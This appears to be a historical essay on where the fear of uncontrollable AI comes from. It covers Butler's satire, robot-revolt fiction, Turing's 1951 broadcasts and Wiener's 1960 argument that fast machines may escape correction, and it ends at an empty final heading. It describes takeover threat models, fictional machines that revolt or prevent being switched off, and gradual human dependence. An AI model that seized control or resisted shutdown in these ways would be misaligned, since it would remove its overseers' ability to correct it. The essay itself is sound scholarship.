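# Where the Fear of Uncontrollable AI Comes From: Science Fiction, the 1990s or Earlier

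## What is feared, and what it means to trace a fear to a source

The fear of uncontrollable artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people will build machines more capable than themselves, without understanding how they work, and then be unable to correct them or turn them off. Novelists, film-makers, mathematicians and computer scientists have put forward versions of it. A blunt recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want AI development to stop. In a passage quoted in the Indian newspaper DT Next, they expect everyone on Earth to die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, based on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

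People who argue over whether this fear is sensible often also argue over where it came from. A common answer is film, particularly *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film in which a military computer network turns on humanity. Riley Curtin, in *Apocalypse Delayed*, a study of the film's 1991 sequel, notes that some people treat the franchise as their main point of reference in public arguments about AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave a looser version of this answer in July 2026. In the interview behind Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he warned policymakers against "some kind of artificial intelligence future that is just not true" and called it science fiction. Huang may have meant only that the fear is false, but calling it science fiction also suggests that it came from fiction, and many listeners will hear it that way.

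The other common answer is the 1990s. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of research on the systems behind chatbots, says that discussion of the risks of autonomous AI began to emerge "in the 1990s and early 2000s". In *History of AI Risk Thought*, pedrochaves, a contributor to the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, credits the "modern era" mainly to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and also points to the extropians' mailing list, an email group of technological optimists that started in 1991. Émile Torres argues in *TESCREAL* that the movement responsible for the race to build human-level AI dates to the early 1990s. This claim is about the wish to build such machines rather than the fear of them, though extropians appear in both Torres's account and pedrochaves's.

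Anyone can test both answers against earlier texts. If the fear began with a film of 1984, no earlier text should contain it, and if it began in the 1990s, it should not appear in earlier technical literature. Both answers look weak at first glance. The Daily Dot points out that creations already rise against their makers in Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* and in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* of 1818, whose hero dreads what his creature's offspring might do to humanity. The survey that dates the fear to the 1990s also lists among the pioneers Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) and who died in 1964.

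Critics of the fear do not agree on a film or the 1990s as its source either. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, considers the fear an ideological distraction from the power of technology companies and traces its current form to a 1965 paper and a 2014 book. The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames science fiction for much loose thinking about AI, but he starts the history of runaway AI in the mid-1940s with the mathematician John von Neumann, who he says considered the idea and rejected it.

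Still, a wrong date does not refute either answer, because "the fear" covers several ideas with separate histories, and "comes from" can mean more than one thing.

### The five parts of the fear

The fear divides into five ideas:

- Takeover: machines come to hold the power over events that people hold now. They might seize it, or people might hand it over a little at a time.
- Action too fast or too literal to correct: a machine does its damage before anyone can step in, or it carries out an instruction exactly as given, against what the person giving it wanted. The short name for the latter is literal obedience.
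- Opacity: the makers of a machine cannot follow how it reaches its results.
- Self-improvement: machines become able to design better machines, which design better ones still. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the rapid growth that would follow an "intelligence explosion". His term for a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person was "ultraintelligent machine"; later writers say "superintelligence".
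- Failure of the off switch: people want to stop a machine and cannot, because it prevents them, or talks them out of it, or has become something they cannot live without.

Any of these can be true without the others. A share-trading program can lose a fortune in seconds even if it has no power over anyone and its programmers understand every line of its code. Machines could take over without improving themselves, since people could hand control to ordinary ones out of convenience. A machine that nobody understands may be harmless. A badly worded order can be a problem even when people fully understand the machine, because it may follow the order literally.

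Separating these parts matters for the history because writers combine them differently, even when they describe the same book. El Louadi reduces Yudkowsky and Soares's case to three links: intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment (the machine's goals clash fatally with human ones). Opacity is not among them, but much of the argument in the sentence that DT Next quotes depends on the state of human understanding. A single date for "the fear" would therefore probably be wrong for at least one of its parts. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about catastrophe from AI, supports this view. He concluded that the ideas did not all come from a handful of great thinkers, but changed and multiplied as they passed between people over many decades.

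### Programmed machines and learning machines

Several of the historical arguments turn on a difference between two kinds of machine.

A programmed machine follows rules that people wrote. A payroll program multiplies hours by a rate because a programmer told it to, and when the payslips are wrong, somebody can find the bad instruction. The search may take a long time, and programs can surprise their authors because rules interact and nobody works out every consequence in advance. But each rule has an author who could, in principle, explain it.

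A learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, so its makers write the procedure for changing but not every rule it follows. This idea is older than the electronic computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes a design that Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, presented to a Cambridge debating club in about 1867. The machine's brain consisted of wheels of various sizes connected by bands. Whenever two wheels moved at the same time, the band between them tightened automatically.

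In Marshall's machine, one wheel might turn when a bell rings and another when fuel arrives. If the bell and fuel often come together, the band between the two wheels tightens until the bell alone tends to turn the fuel wheel, which means the machine has learned an association. Marshall also described how it might learn from the good and bad results of its own actions. He set the rule for tightening the bands but didn't decide which ones would end up tight. After a year of use, someone could open the case and measure every band but still not find a list of rules. The models behind today's chatbots learn by adjusting billions of numbers instead of bands, and their makers face the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

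The old reassurance that a machine can do only what its makers tell it to do is true of a programmed machine, though not very comforting, because makers can tell it the wrong thing. With a learning machine, it is true only of the learning procedure. Literal obedience is therefore a danger with both kinds, but opacity is a much harder problem with machines that learn.

### What "traces to" can mean

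Someone who traces a fear to a source may be claiming that the source stated it first, passed it on to later thinkers, or made it widespread, and each claim needs different evidence.

A first statement is the earliest known text that sets out an idea. Every such claim rests on a dated text and is provisional, because finding an earlier one would overturn it. Taylor and Dorin acknowledge that they searched mainly in English for their survey and that relevant works may exist in other languages. Modern readers may also read later ideas into old texts. Muehlhauser's timeline credits a 1947 story by Jack Williamson with "perverse instantiation", a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced more than sixty years later. That may be fair, but the story counts only if it contains the idea, under any name, without a modern reader having to fill in the gaps.

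Transmission is the passing of an idea from one author to another, and showing it requires a citation, a meeting or the later author's own testimony. E. M. Forster gave such testimony. His 1909 story *The Machine Stops* describes people who have grown physically feeble inside a machine that meets all their needs, and Taylor and Dorin report that he later acknowledged the influence of Samuel Butler, who had imagined a similar decline in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). George Eliot's case is more doubtful. She published a dialogue about self-reproducing machines in 1879, and Butler thought she had "cribbed" it from him, but Taylor and Dorin find the truth more complicated. Eliot's narrator remarks that such ideas "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs". Whenever two texts look alike, both writers may have reached the idea independently, after seeing the same steam engines and reading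 Darwin.

Claims about films need the same caution. In Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024), a film lecturer says that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), influenced *The Terminator*, and points to both machines' red eyes. The influence is plausible, but a statement from Cameron would be better evidence than a resemblance. Evidence from the 1990s is hard to access because the extropians agreed to keep their early discussions private, and Muehlhauser could not publish them without the consent of everyone involved. Some of the spread of ideas that the 1990s answer relies on may have left no public trace.

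Spread means how many people hold an idea and how it reached them. Audience figures are some evidence of this. *The Terminator* opened in 1,012 American cinemas and took more than $9.7 million in ten days, according to the Bangor essay. But people can watch the film without coming to fear AI, and someone who mentions it when asked about AI may be using it as shorthand for a worry that came from somewhere else. Good evidence would be surveys that ask people what they fear and where they met the idea, or experiments that show a film to some people and not to others and then compare their opinions.

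Much of what journalists write about how the fear spread doesn't meet this standard. National Geographic credits HAL with planting in the public imagination the idea of machines too intelligent to control, and Startup Daily says the six Terminator films have an "outsize influence" on how people frame the danger. Both may be right, but neither bases its claim on a measurement. Nick Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* gives more concrete evidence. In it, staff of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other threats, recall that the Terminator turned up in every article about their early work on AI risk. Their recollection is direct testimony about the imagery journalists used, but it doesn't show what readers believed.

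A work can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. When Muehlhauser published his timeline, a reader wanted *The Terminator* on it because "This is what most people think of when it comes to AI risk". Muehlhauser had left it out because he could think of no important new idea that the film introduced. The thread ended in near agreement, with the suggestion that the film mattered for "bringing old ideas to the attention of the broader public". Both could be right, since the reader was talking about how ideas spread and Muehlhauser about where they were first stated.

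An early statement of an idea can also have little influence. Marshall described a learning machine in the 1860s, but his paper had only a small audience at the time and did not appear in print until 1994, so there is little reason to think it shaped anyone's fear of AI.

### Fiction, satire and technical writing

Whether the fear comes from fiction depends on which texts count as fiction. Here, fiction means novels, stories, plays and films that present invented events. Science fiction is fiction that starts from a "fictional but scientifically explainable novelty", a definition Grba quotes from the scholar Isabella Hermann. It includes *R.U.R.* and *The Machine Stops*, although both predate the American science fiction magazines, which first appeared in the 1920s. In technical writing, an author argues in earnest for a claim about real or possible machines, whether in a journal article,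 a lecture or a radio talk. A text's category does not depend on its author's profession. Vinge, for example, published a novel about superintelligence in 1992 and a technical essay on the same subject in 1993. Satire mocks its target by pushing an argument or a situation to absurdity, and it can be a story or an essay.

*Darwin Among the Machines* is the hardest text to place because it combines many jokes with an argument. Samuel Butler published it as a letter in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, under the signature "Cellarius". He calls a watch a "little animal", regrets that courtship between steam engines still seems remote, and presents the subject "gratis to the members of the Philosophical Society". But he also argues that people are creating their own successors as masters of the Earth, and he therefore demands that every machine be destroyed.

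The letter has no characters or plot, so it makes poor fiction, but it is not a sober forecast either. A later article in The Press, held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, describes it as "an article in the form of a letter to the editor", which identifies its format but not its tone. Muehlhauser reads it as serious. In his timeline, Butler "worries", and the call to destroy the machines becomes a policy recommendation. That reading misses the jokes and is hard to square with what Butler wrote next. Taylor and Dorin recount that he published another letter in 1865 that treated machines as extensions of the human body and a benefit to human evolution, then returned to the danger in *Erewhon*. Since Butler argued both sides within about two years, he was plausibly trying out an argument and may not have been frightened at all.

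Butler's 1863 letter is best described as satire. The text gives little support for classing it as science fiction, which would suggest that the fear of takeover was a literary invention, or as argument, which would suggest that the fear began as a serious inference from Darwin. Butler's sincerity hardly matters for dating the first statement of the idea, because he wrote it down whether he believed it or not. It would matter to a claim that people in 1863 were actually afraid of machines taking over, and one comic letter is weak evidence for that.

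### Chronology

The main dates run from the publication of Shelley's novel to the founding of the Singularity Institute, the AI risk research organisation that grew out of Yudkowsky's work.

- 1818: Mary Shelley, *Frankenstein*
- 1863: Samuel Butler, *Darwin Among the Machines*
- 1920: Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.*
- 1947: Jack Williamson, *With Folded Hands*
- 1951: Alan Turing, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*
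- 1960: Norbert Wiener, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*
- 1965: I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*
- 1968: Stanley Kubrick, *2001: A Space Odyssey*
- 1984: James Cameron, *The Terminator*
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*
- 2000: Singularity Institute

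## Machines that take over from people: stories, satire and Turing

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) contains little about takeover, although people often use its name for the whole fear of runaway machines. Victor Frankenstein brings an inert body to life, recoils from it and abandons it. The creature, which calls itself "wretched, helpless, and alone", later kills several people Victor loves. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, a study of Alan Turing's humour, stresses that the creature gets no protection, help or education in its infancy, which suggests that neglect did as much harm as the experiment. Victor does lose control of what he made, but it is a single living being rather than a machine, and its grievance is against one man. Humanity as a whole is in danger only in Victor's fears about what the creature's offspring might do.

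Benjamin Disraeli, the novelist and future prime minister, wrote about real machines a generation later. In *Coningsby* (1844), his narrator looks at industrial Manchester and asks why anyone should say that a machine does not live. The narrator adds that the sight of "machines making machines" fills the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation". Disraeli never says what the speculation is, and the passage doesn't mention machines taking over.

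Disraeli gave no reason to expect machines to keep changing until they surpassed people, but Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) suggested one. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of self-reproducing machines, quotes an 1860 review in which Darwin's American colleague Asa Gray used boats to illustrate natural selection. Owners try a new rig or rudder, the best designs spread, and the old ones go out of use like extinct species. "If boats could engender", Gray wrote, they would pass on their variations as cattle do. This may be the first published comparison between biological evolution and the development of technology. Gray was only explaining Darwin's theory and drew no conclusion about the future of people.

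### Butler's argument

Samuel Butler did draw one, three years later. He was a Cambridge graduate in his twenties who farmed sheep in New Zealand, and he had read Darwin soon after he arrived there. The letter he sent to The Press in 1863, which the blog Rough Type reprints in full, has a clear chain of reasoning under the jokes:

1. Machines have developed far faster than animals or plants. Butler starts from the lever and ends with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship.
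2. Something like natural selection drives the change. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things.
3. People keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will become for them what intellect is for humans.
4. Machines will therefore surpass their makers, in self-control as well as in power, because greed, jealousy and ambition will never trouble them.
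5. For a long time they will still need people to feed them, mend them and build more of them, so they will treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs.
6. That need may end. Machines already help to make other machines, and people have an interest in taking this further.
7. More people spend their lives tending machines every day, so the moment when machines hold "the real supremacy over the world" is only a matter of time.

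In the letter's argument, machines gain supremacy over people as a by-product of many sensible decisions to buy a better engine. Nobody builds a hostile machine, and no machine plots anything. Taylor and Dorin's survey of self-reproducing, evolving machines contains nothing earlier of the kind, so for now the letter is the first known statement of machine takeover, in its gradual form.

Butler's argument has gaps. He relies on analogy to get from a device that regulates its own speed to an intellect, which is a much greater thing. At the last step he simply asserts that no "truly philosophic mind" could doubt the outcome. His conclusion is also in tension with his second step, because if people select machines for usefulness, machines that dominate people should sell badly. Butler didn't address this problem in 1863.

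His remedy was "war to the death", in which people would destroy every machine and go back to the primeval condition of the race. He expected readers to object that this was impossible. He answered that if people cannot do it, "the mischief is already done", and they are slaves who have accepted their slavery. A reader who dismisses the proposal as impossible has therefore conceded the argument. His answer also describes one way an off switch can fail, when people cannot stop the machines because they can no longer live without them.

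Butler recalled in a later edition of *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged his 1863 letter in 1865 for a London paper, The Reasoner. By 1872 he had expanded it into three chapters of the novel, called "The Book of the Machines". In these chapters, a philosopher in the imaginary country of Erewhon warned that machines might evolve consciousness, enslave people and replace them. The Erewhonians eventually destroyed their machinery, as the letter had proposed.

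In *Erewhon*, Butler fills some of the gaps in the letter's argument. He answers the obvious objection that no steam engine has ever given birth to another. A complicated machine, he argues, is more like "a city or society" than a single animal, and other machines have systematically produced nearly every machine in existence. Plants that depend on bees to pollinate them still reproduce, and so do ant colonies in which only a few members breed. He also explains why people would go on selecting machines that harm them. Such machines exploit a "grovelling preference" for material over spiritual interests, so buyers get what they want today and suffer for it later. He adds a new danger, that machines may make strong and weak people so nearly equal that natural selection stops maintaining the human body, which then withers.

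George Eliot's dialogue of 1879, which Butler suspected of borrowing from him, has a bleaker ending. Her narrator expects machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves to put the least skilled out of work first and the most intellectual last. Humanity then dies out. The machines carry on with work as intricate as human language, but there is "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". By 1879, British writers had imagined people becoming the machines' pets, feeble dependants and extinct predecessors, all without the machines using violence.

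### Revolt, and Asimov's reply to it

Storytellers introduced violence. In Ambrose Bierce's *Moxon's Master*, a story of the 1890s, a chess-playing automaton loses a game and strangles its inventor. Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, recalls that Edgar Allan Poe had argued in the 1830s that a commercially exhibited chess automaton must be a fraud. Poe reasoned that nothing in a chess position dictates the next move, so a fixed mechanism could never cope with an opponent's free choices. By making his machine play chess, Bierce gave it the judgement that Poe thought impossible. The story is still closer to *Frankenstein* than to Butler, because the machine kills one man but does not take over from people.

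Karel Čapek combined revolt with gradual replacement in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot" into English. His robots look human. Their makers build them from biochemical parts, leave out feelings and the ability to reproduce as superfluous, and sell them as cheap labour. Robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, and people hold only the senior posts, so much of the takeover has happened before any violence begins. Then a scientist experiments with giving robots pain and irritability. The robots come to despise their masters, rise up and surround the factory.

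The people inside can now bargain only with the written formula for the robots' living material. Without it, the robots cannot reproduce and will die out. Butler's fifth and sixth steps also concern machines' dependence on people to reproduce, which Čapek dramatized as a siege. Taylor and Dorin see a similarity to *Erewhon* in the robots' collective reproduction, but they cite no statement by Čapek comparable to Forster's acknowledgement of Butler, so their only evidence of a link is the resemblance.

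American magazines regularly published such stories from the 1920s. In Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926), a scientist gives consciousness to a metal brain. While he is away, it builds giants three hundred feet high to conquer the world. Other writers stayed closer to Butler. S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) presents the machines' victory as the next stage of evolution. In Laurence Manning's *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), robots from another world laugh at people for thinking themselves the masters of their technology, pointing out that people feed machines, tend them and build better ones every year.

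Isaac Asimov later said he had grown tired of robots that turned on their makers. In the early 1940s he gave his fictional robots built-in rules, the Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey people unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Robots that must put human safety first and obedience second cannot revolt. Many of Asimov's plots involve cases where the Laws clash or lead somewhere unexpected.

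Many other writers adopted the Laws. Groff Conklin, who edited a 1954 anthology of stories about thinking machines, thought they had greatly strengthened the idea of the robot as a "nonrebelling servant". But the Laws were a response to a fictional plot, and they worked because Asimov could decide what his robots were like. The stories assume that makers can write a rule into a machine and rely on it, which is in doubt for a machine that learns.

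### What computer stories were about in 1962

Marcia Ascher taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College. In December 1962 she published a survey of computer stories in Computers and Automation, a magazine for people who worked with the machines. Her bibliography lists 28 works of fiction, 25 of them from 1947 or later.

She sorted them partly by theme and partly by what the computers did. Her themes were machines dominating people, misused technology destroying people, creativity, social responsibility, and "literal fulfilment", in which a computer follows careless instructions exactly. Her other headings covered uses such as elections, counselling, chess and government.

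Ascher called domination an early theme that "no longer seems to be a major theme", and her examples support this. Under that heading she discusses *Erewhon*, *Moxon's Master* and *The Metal Giants*, all written before there were electronic computers, and only one later story, Robert Sherman's *Problem for Emmy* (1952). In it, a computer starts doing simple sums that nobody asked for and then types "Who am I?" over and over, which is eerie but isn't domination. Kingsley Amis, whose study *New Maps of Hell* she quotes, had even noticed "a complacency about man's ability to keep his creations under physical control".

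She suggested two reasons. The first was that she had left out robots, and computers in stories usually can't move about. The second was that Asimov's Laws had made the robots that did appear less dangerous. Leaving out robots limits the finding considerably. It excludes Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), in which military robots grow too dangerous for their designers to approach and go on to build new kinds of killer robot. Her selection was also personal, and six of the 25 recent stories had appeared in *Computers and Automation* itself.

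A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as domination. Ascher reserved the heading for conscious machines that turn on people. If takeover includes people handing over power bit by bit, several stories under her other headings qualify. In Robert Wells's *Alicia Marches on Washington* (The Saturday Evening Post, 1961), a woman tries to return a mistaken tax refund and discovers that the "boss" of the tax service is a computer, because no human brain can grasp the system any more. In Asimov's *Franchise* (1955), a computer decides a national election after questioning a single voter. In Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads* (1961), novelists smash the machines that write all fiction and then find that they cannot write a sentence themselves. The machines in these stories don't revolt, but people have come to depend on them, as Butler would have recognised. I think Ascher's sample is better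 described as showing a decline in stories about revolt, but not in stories about dependence.

Ascher's survey appeared between Norbert Wiener's warning about automation in 1960 and I. J. Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines in 1965. If technical authors had simply absorbed the fear from the science fiction around them, computer stories of those years should be full of machines seizing power, and the ones she surveyed are not. Ascher wrote that domination by machines might not be uppermost in writers' minds but might still disturb the public. Her evidence was a 1961 editorial in her local newspaper, which raised the fear of machines taking over and then reassured readers that "one can always pull out the plug". Older fiction could still have been a source of the fear, and it is a documented one for the best-known technical author of the 1950s.

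### Turing's two talks

Alan Turing set out the theory behind the general-purpose computer in 1936, and by 1951 he was working with one of the first such machines at the University of Manchester. That year he discussed machines overtaking people in two talks for BBC radio. Later writers often confuse the two talks.

Turing gave *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951 on the highbrow Third Programme, as part of a series that Jones (2004) describes in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. The other speakers mostly gave plain accounts of what computers did, and listeners heard repeated reassurances that the work was not leading to "electronic brains". Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, told them that a machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Turing, however, said calling computers brains was not altogether unreasonable.

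Near the end, Turing said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do ..." Even if people could keep machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humanity. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in theory, he said, but people have stopped worrying about it because they have lived with pigs and rats for so long without the animals getting much cleverer. The danger from machines was "much closer". If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it "can give us anxiety".

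The other talk was *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. According to one summary, Turing gave it on The '51 Society, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio in which a panel responded to the week's guest. He asked listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that intelligent machines were possible, and to consider what would follow. He said intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

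Turing expected that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people would eventually have to expect machines "to take control", and he cited Butler's *Erewhon* for how this would happen.

### Was he joking?

Several people who know Turing's work well have thought so. Jack Copeland, who edited a standard 2004 collection of his papers, wrote of the 1951 predictions, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff". Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, describes Turing's response to the fear of runaway AI as "gentle mockery", though she grants it "a serious edge". Oxford University Press's 2018 essay *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that Turing made fun of both the enthusiasts and the alarmists, signalling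 his irony by citing a satire. The essay shares arguments and quotations with Proudfoot's paper, so the two are not independent readings.

There is a fair case that Turing was joking about machines taking over. When The Times asked him in 1949 about machines that write sonnets, he replied that another machine would appreciate such a sonnet better. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's College, Cambridge, remembered that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing's picture of intellectuals busy trying to follow their machines' conversation also makes fun of the intellectuals. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* confirms that no recording of his broadcasts was kept, so readers have only the scripts from which to judge his tone.

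However, the scripts don't fit the mocking reading very well. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in the Heretical Theory talk and the pig and the rat in the other broadcast, but the Oxford essay presents the line about the pig and the rat as something he added while signalling irony with *Erewhon*.

The essay also stops quoting too early. Taken alone, the remark about pigs and rats seems to dismiss the danger. In the script, it sets up a contrast. People can ignore the animals because any threat from them is millions of years away, but that reason doesn't apply to machines. The next sentences contain the estimate of a thousand years and the word "anxiety". If Turing had wanted to show that the fear of machines was silly, he would have had little reason to explain why it was less silly than a fear of pigs and rats.

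Turing's reference to *Erewhon* is also weak evidence of irony, because readers disagree about what Butler was mocking. Proudfoot takes Butler's target to be opponents of the machine age. Gonçalves calls the machine chapters a satire of Darwin's theory. Commentators cited in *Babbage Meets Darwin* are divided on whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him. Turing also gave his own reasons for expecting machines to take control before he used the book to specify how they would do it.

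Gonçalves reads both talks as satire with a serious point, and his best evidence is that Turing kept returning to the subject. In a 1947 lecture, Turing predicted that computers would take over the work of their "masters" as well as their servants. He said the masters might resist by hiding their work behind mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report, he listed objections to intelligent machines, including people's unwillingness to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced his famous test, Turing (1950) called a similar attitude "Heads in the Sand". People with this attitude hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful.

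Turing dismissed this objection. In 1948 he called it "purely emotional" and said it hardly needed refuting. His complaint was about the inference, since a dreadful consequence is no reason to believe that a thing is impossible. A defender of the mocking reading could cite the passage because it shows him making light of people's dread, but he was mocking people who dealt with the threat by denying that machines could ever think, much as the ostrich in the proverb hides from a real danger.

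Gonçalves also argues, more boldly, that Turing was targeting intellectuals in powerful positions more than humanity, and that he hoped machines taught by individual owners would spread power more evenly. Turing's jibes at intellectuals support the claim about his target. The evidence for his hope is weaker, and includes a remembered quip about proud owners repeating the funny things their machines said that morning. That hope is also hard to reconcile with the broadcasts, where Turing said that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" and that machines would take control, but didn't mention distributing that control among people.

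Turing seems to have meant the prediction and enjoyed the discomfort it caused. He thought machines might well surpass people and end up in charge, though probably not for a long time. He declined to reassure anybody, but he also didn't call for anything to stop. It is harder to say whether he was afraid. He used the words "danger" and "anxiety", but also "humbled", and Proudfoot may be right that he almost welcomed the lesson.

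### From Butler to Turing

Whatever the tone of *Erewhon*, Turing's citations establish that an idea from this Victorian satire reached one of the founders of computing. He listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper in the philosophy journal Mind, and he named *Erewhon* on the radio in 1951. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the book in his late teens, and thought it "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine", though she was guessing at his thoughts.

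Other people could have reminded Turing of Butler. Nicholas Furbank, one of Turing's closest friends, published a study of Butler in 1948, the year he met Turing. In June 1949, two years before Turing mentioned *Erewhon* on air, a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, answered Turing's remarks about sonnets with a letter to The Times. He warned that even materialists might have to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines".

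Turing seems to have taken from Butler the picture of machines as a rival species that could displace humanity. Butler based his argument on the speed of mechanical progress and people's growing dependence on machines, while Turing based his on machines that learn, outlive their teachers and teach one another. A closer parallel is in Turing's 1950 paper, which compares the education of a "child machine" with evolution and replaces natural selection with the experimenter's judgement. Butler had similarly replaced it with usefulness to people. Turing may have taken this idea from Butler too, but the similarity alone can't show it.

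The broadcasts themselves probably did little to spread the fear. Jones cites a 1949 estimate that a typical Third Programme broadcast had about 90,000 listeners. He could find only one review of Turing's talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly The Listener. Armstrong struggled to follow the talk and disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think", not "because it frightens me".

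Turing gave reasons why machines might take control, but he did not explain what they would do with it or why the result might be bad for the people whose instructions had set the machines going. Norbert Wiener, who also drew on Butler, had an answer by 1960.

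## Machines that act too fast and too literally: Wiener and Samuel in 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which makes them both effective and dangerous. He was rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and so Butler had been wrong about machines taking control. The paper is a version of a lecture Wiener gave to American scientists in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal *Science* published it on 6 May 1960.

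### Why a switch is not enough

Wiener conceded that people might eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they could build, but perhaps only after it had finished its task, or even generations later. The machines of 1960 already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so one of them might complete a job long before anybody understood how it was doing it. People could still criticise its methods, but too late to matter. Wiener compared them to a driver who sees a wall but cannot react before his car hits it.

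Wiener's next premise was that people use feedback to correct what they do, noticing the result of an action and adjusting. In the disease locomotor ataxia, a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be healthy, but he cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his body. Wiener thought the owner of a fast machine could similarly have a working off switch but lack the information that would make him use it, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

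It follows that people can lose control of a machine less intelligent than they are. Butler and Turing had both expected machines to surpass people before taking over. Wiener's argument requires only a machine that works quickly, does things nobody can undo and gives the people in charge too little information. The machine does not have to want anything or resist anybody. This is the strongest part of the article, because nobody doubts that people are slow. The danger is conditional, though, because makers could slow a machine down or have it wait for approval at each step. It arises when they give up those checks for the sake of speed.

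The standard engineering remedy is to make a device fail harmlessly. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener accepted this remedy for known dangers, since a pump that breaks down by emptying itself is better than one that explodes. But somebody has to recognise a danger before designing a harmless way to fail, and he thought a remote threat to humanity's survival might go unrecognised until it was very close.

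### A program that beat its programmer

As evidence that machines could exceed their designers' limits, Wiener cited a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A simple checkers program scores each possible move. It measures a few features of the resulting position, such as how many pieces the player has, how freely they can move and how many squares they command. It then multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks the move with the highest total. Such a program has what Wiener called a rigid personality, and a trick that beats it once will beat it every time.

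A learning program also revises the weights. From time to time it goes through the record of past games to find the weights that best separate positions in won games from those in lost ones. Wiener gave an example in which the weights for command, mobility and number of pieces change from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. If one move gains one unit of command and another gains three units of mobility, the old weights give them scores of 9 and 12, so the program chooses mobility. The new weights give them 10 and 9, so it chooses command, without anyone having told it to switch.

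Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of training, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. He concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

That is too strong for the evidence. Samuel could no longer predict the program or outplay it at checkers, but he could still switch it off or rewrite it, and it never did anything except play checkers. Wiener had drawn the missing distinction himself in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he separated a machine's preferences, which experience can change, from its constraints, which experience can't change. If the makers of a chess machine build in the rules as constraints, it can learn new tactics but will go on playing chess. If they don't, it "may change without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely. How far a learning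 machine can stray therefore depends partly on what its makers have fixed. In 1960 Wiener granted that the checkers program could consider only a rigid list of factors.

The program better supports Wiener's point about understanding. He observed that programming a machine this way tends to leave its designers and operators without a working grasp of how it reaches many of its conclusions. This makes it hard for them to foresee a harmful result in time to prevent it.

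Wiener also argued from slavery, which he called self-contradictory as well as cruel. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent, so that he can help them, and subservient. But "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and Wiener thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines work at a higher level.

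This argument is weaker than the one about speed, because a Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not explain why a machine would have any. A more modest version of the argument does not require the machine to have wishes. People who rely on a helper because its judgement is better than theirs cannot easily check that judgement, so the helper ends up making decisions that are nominally up to them.

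### Getting exactly what one asked for

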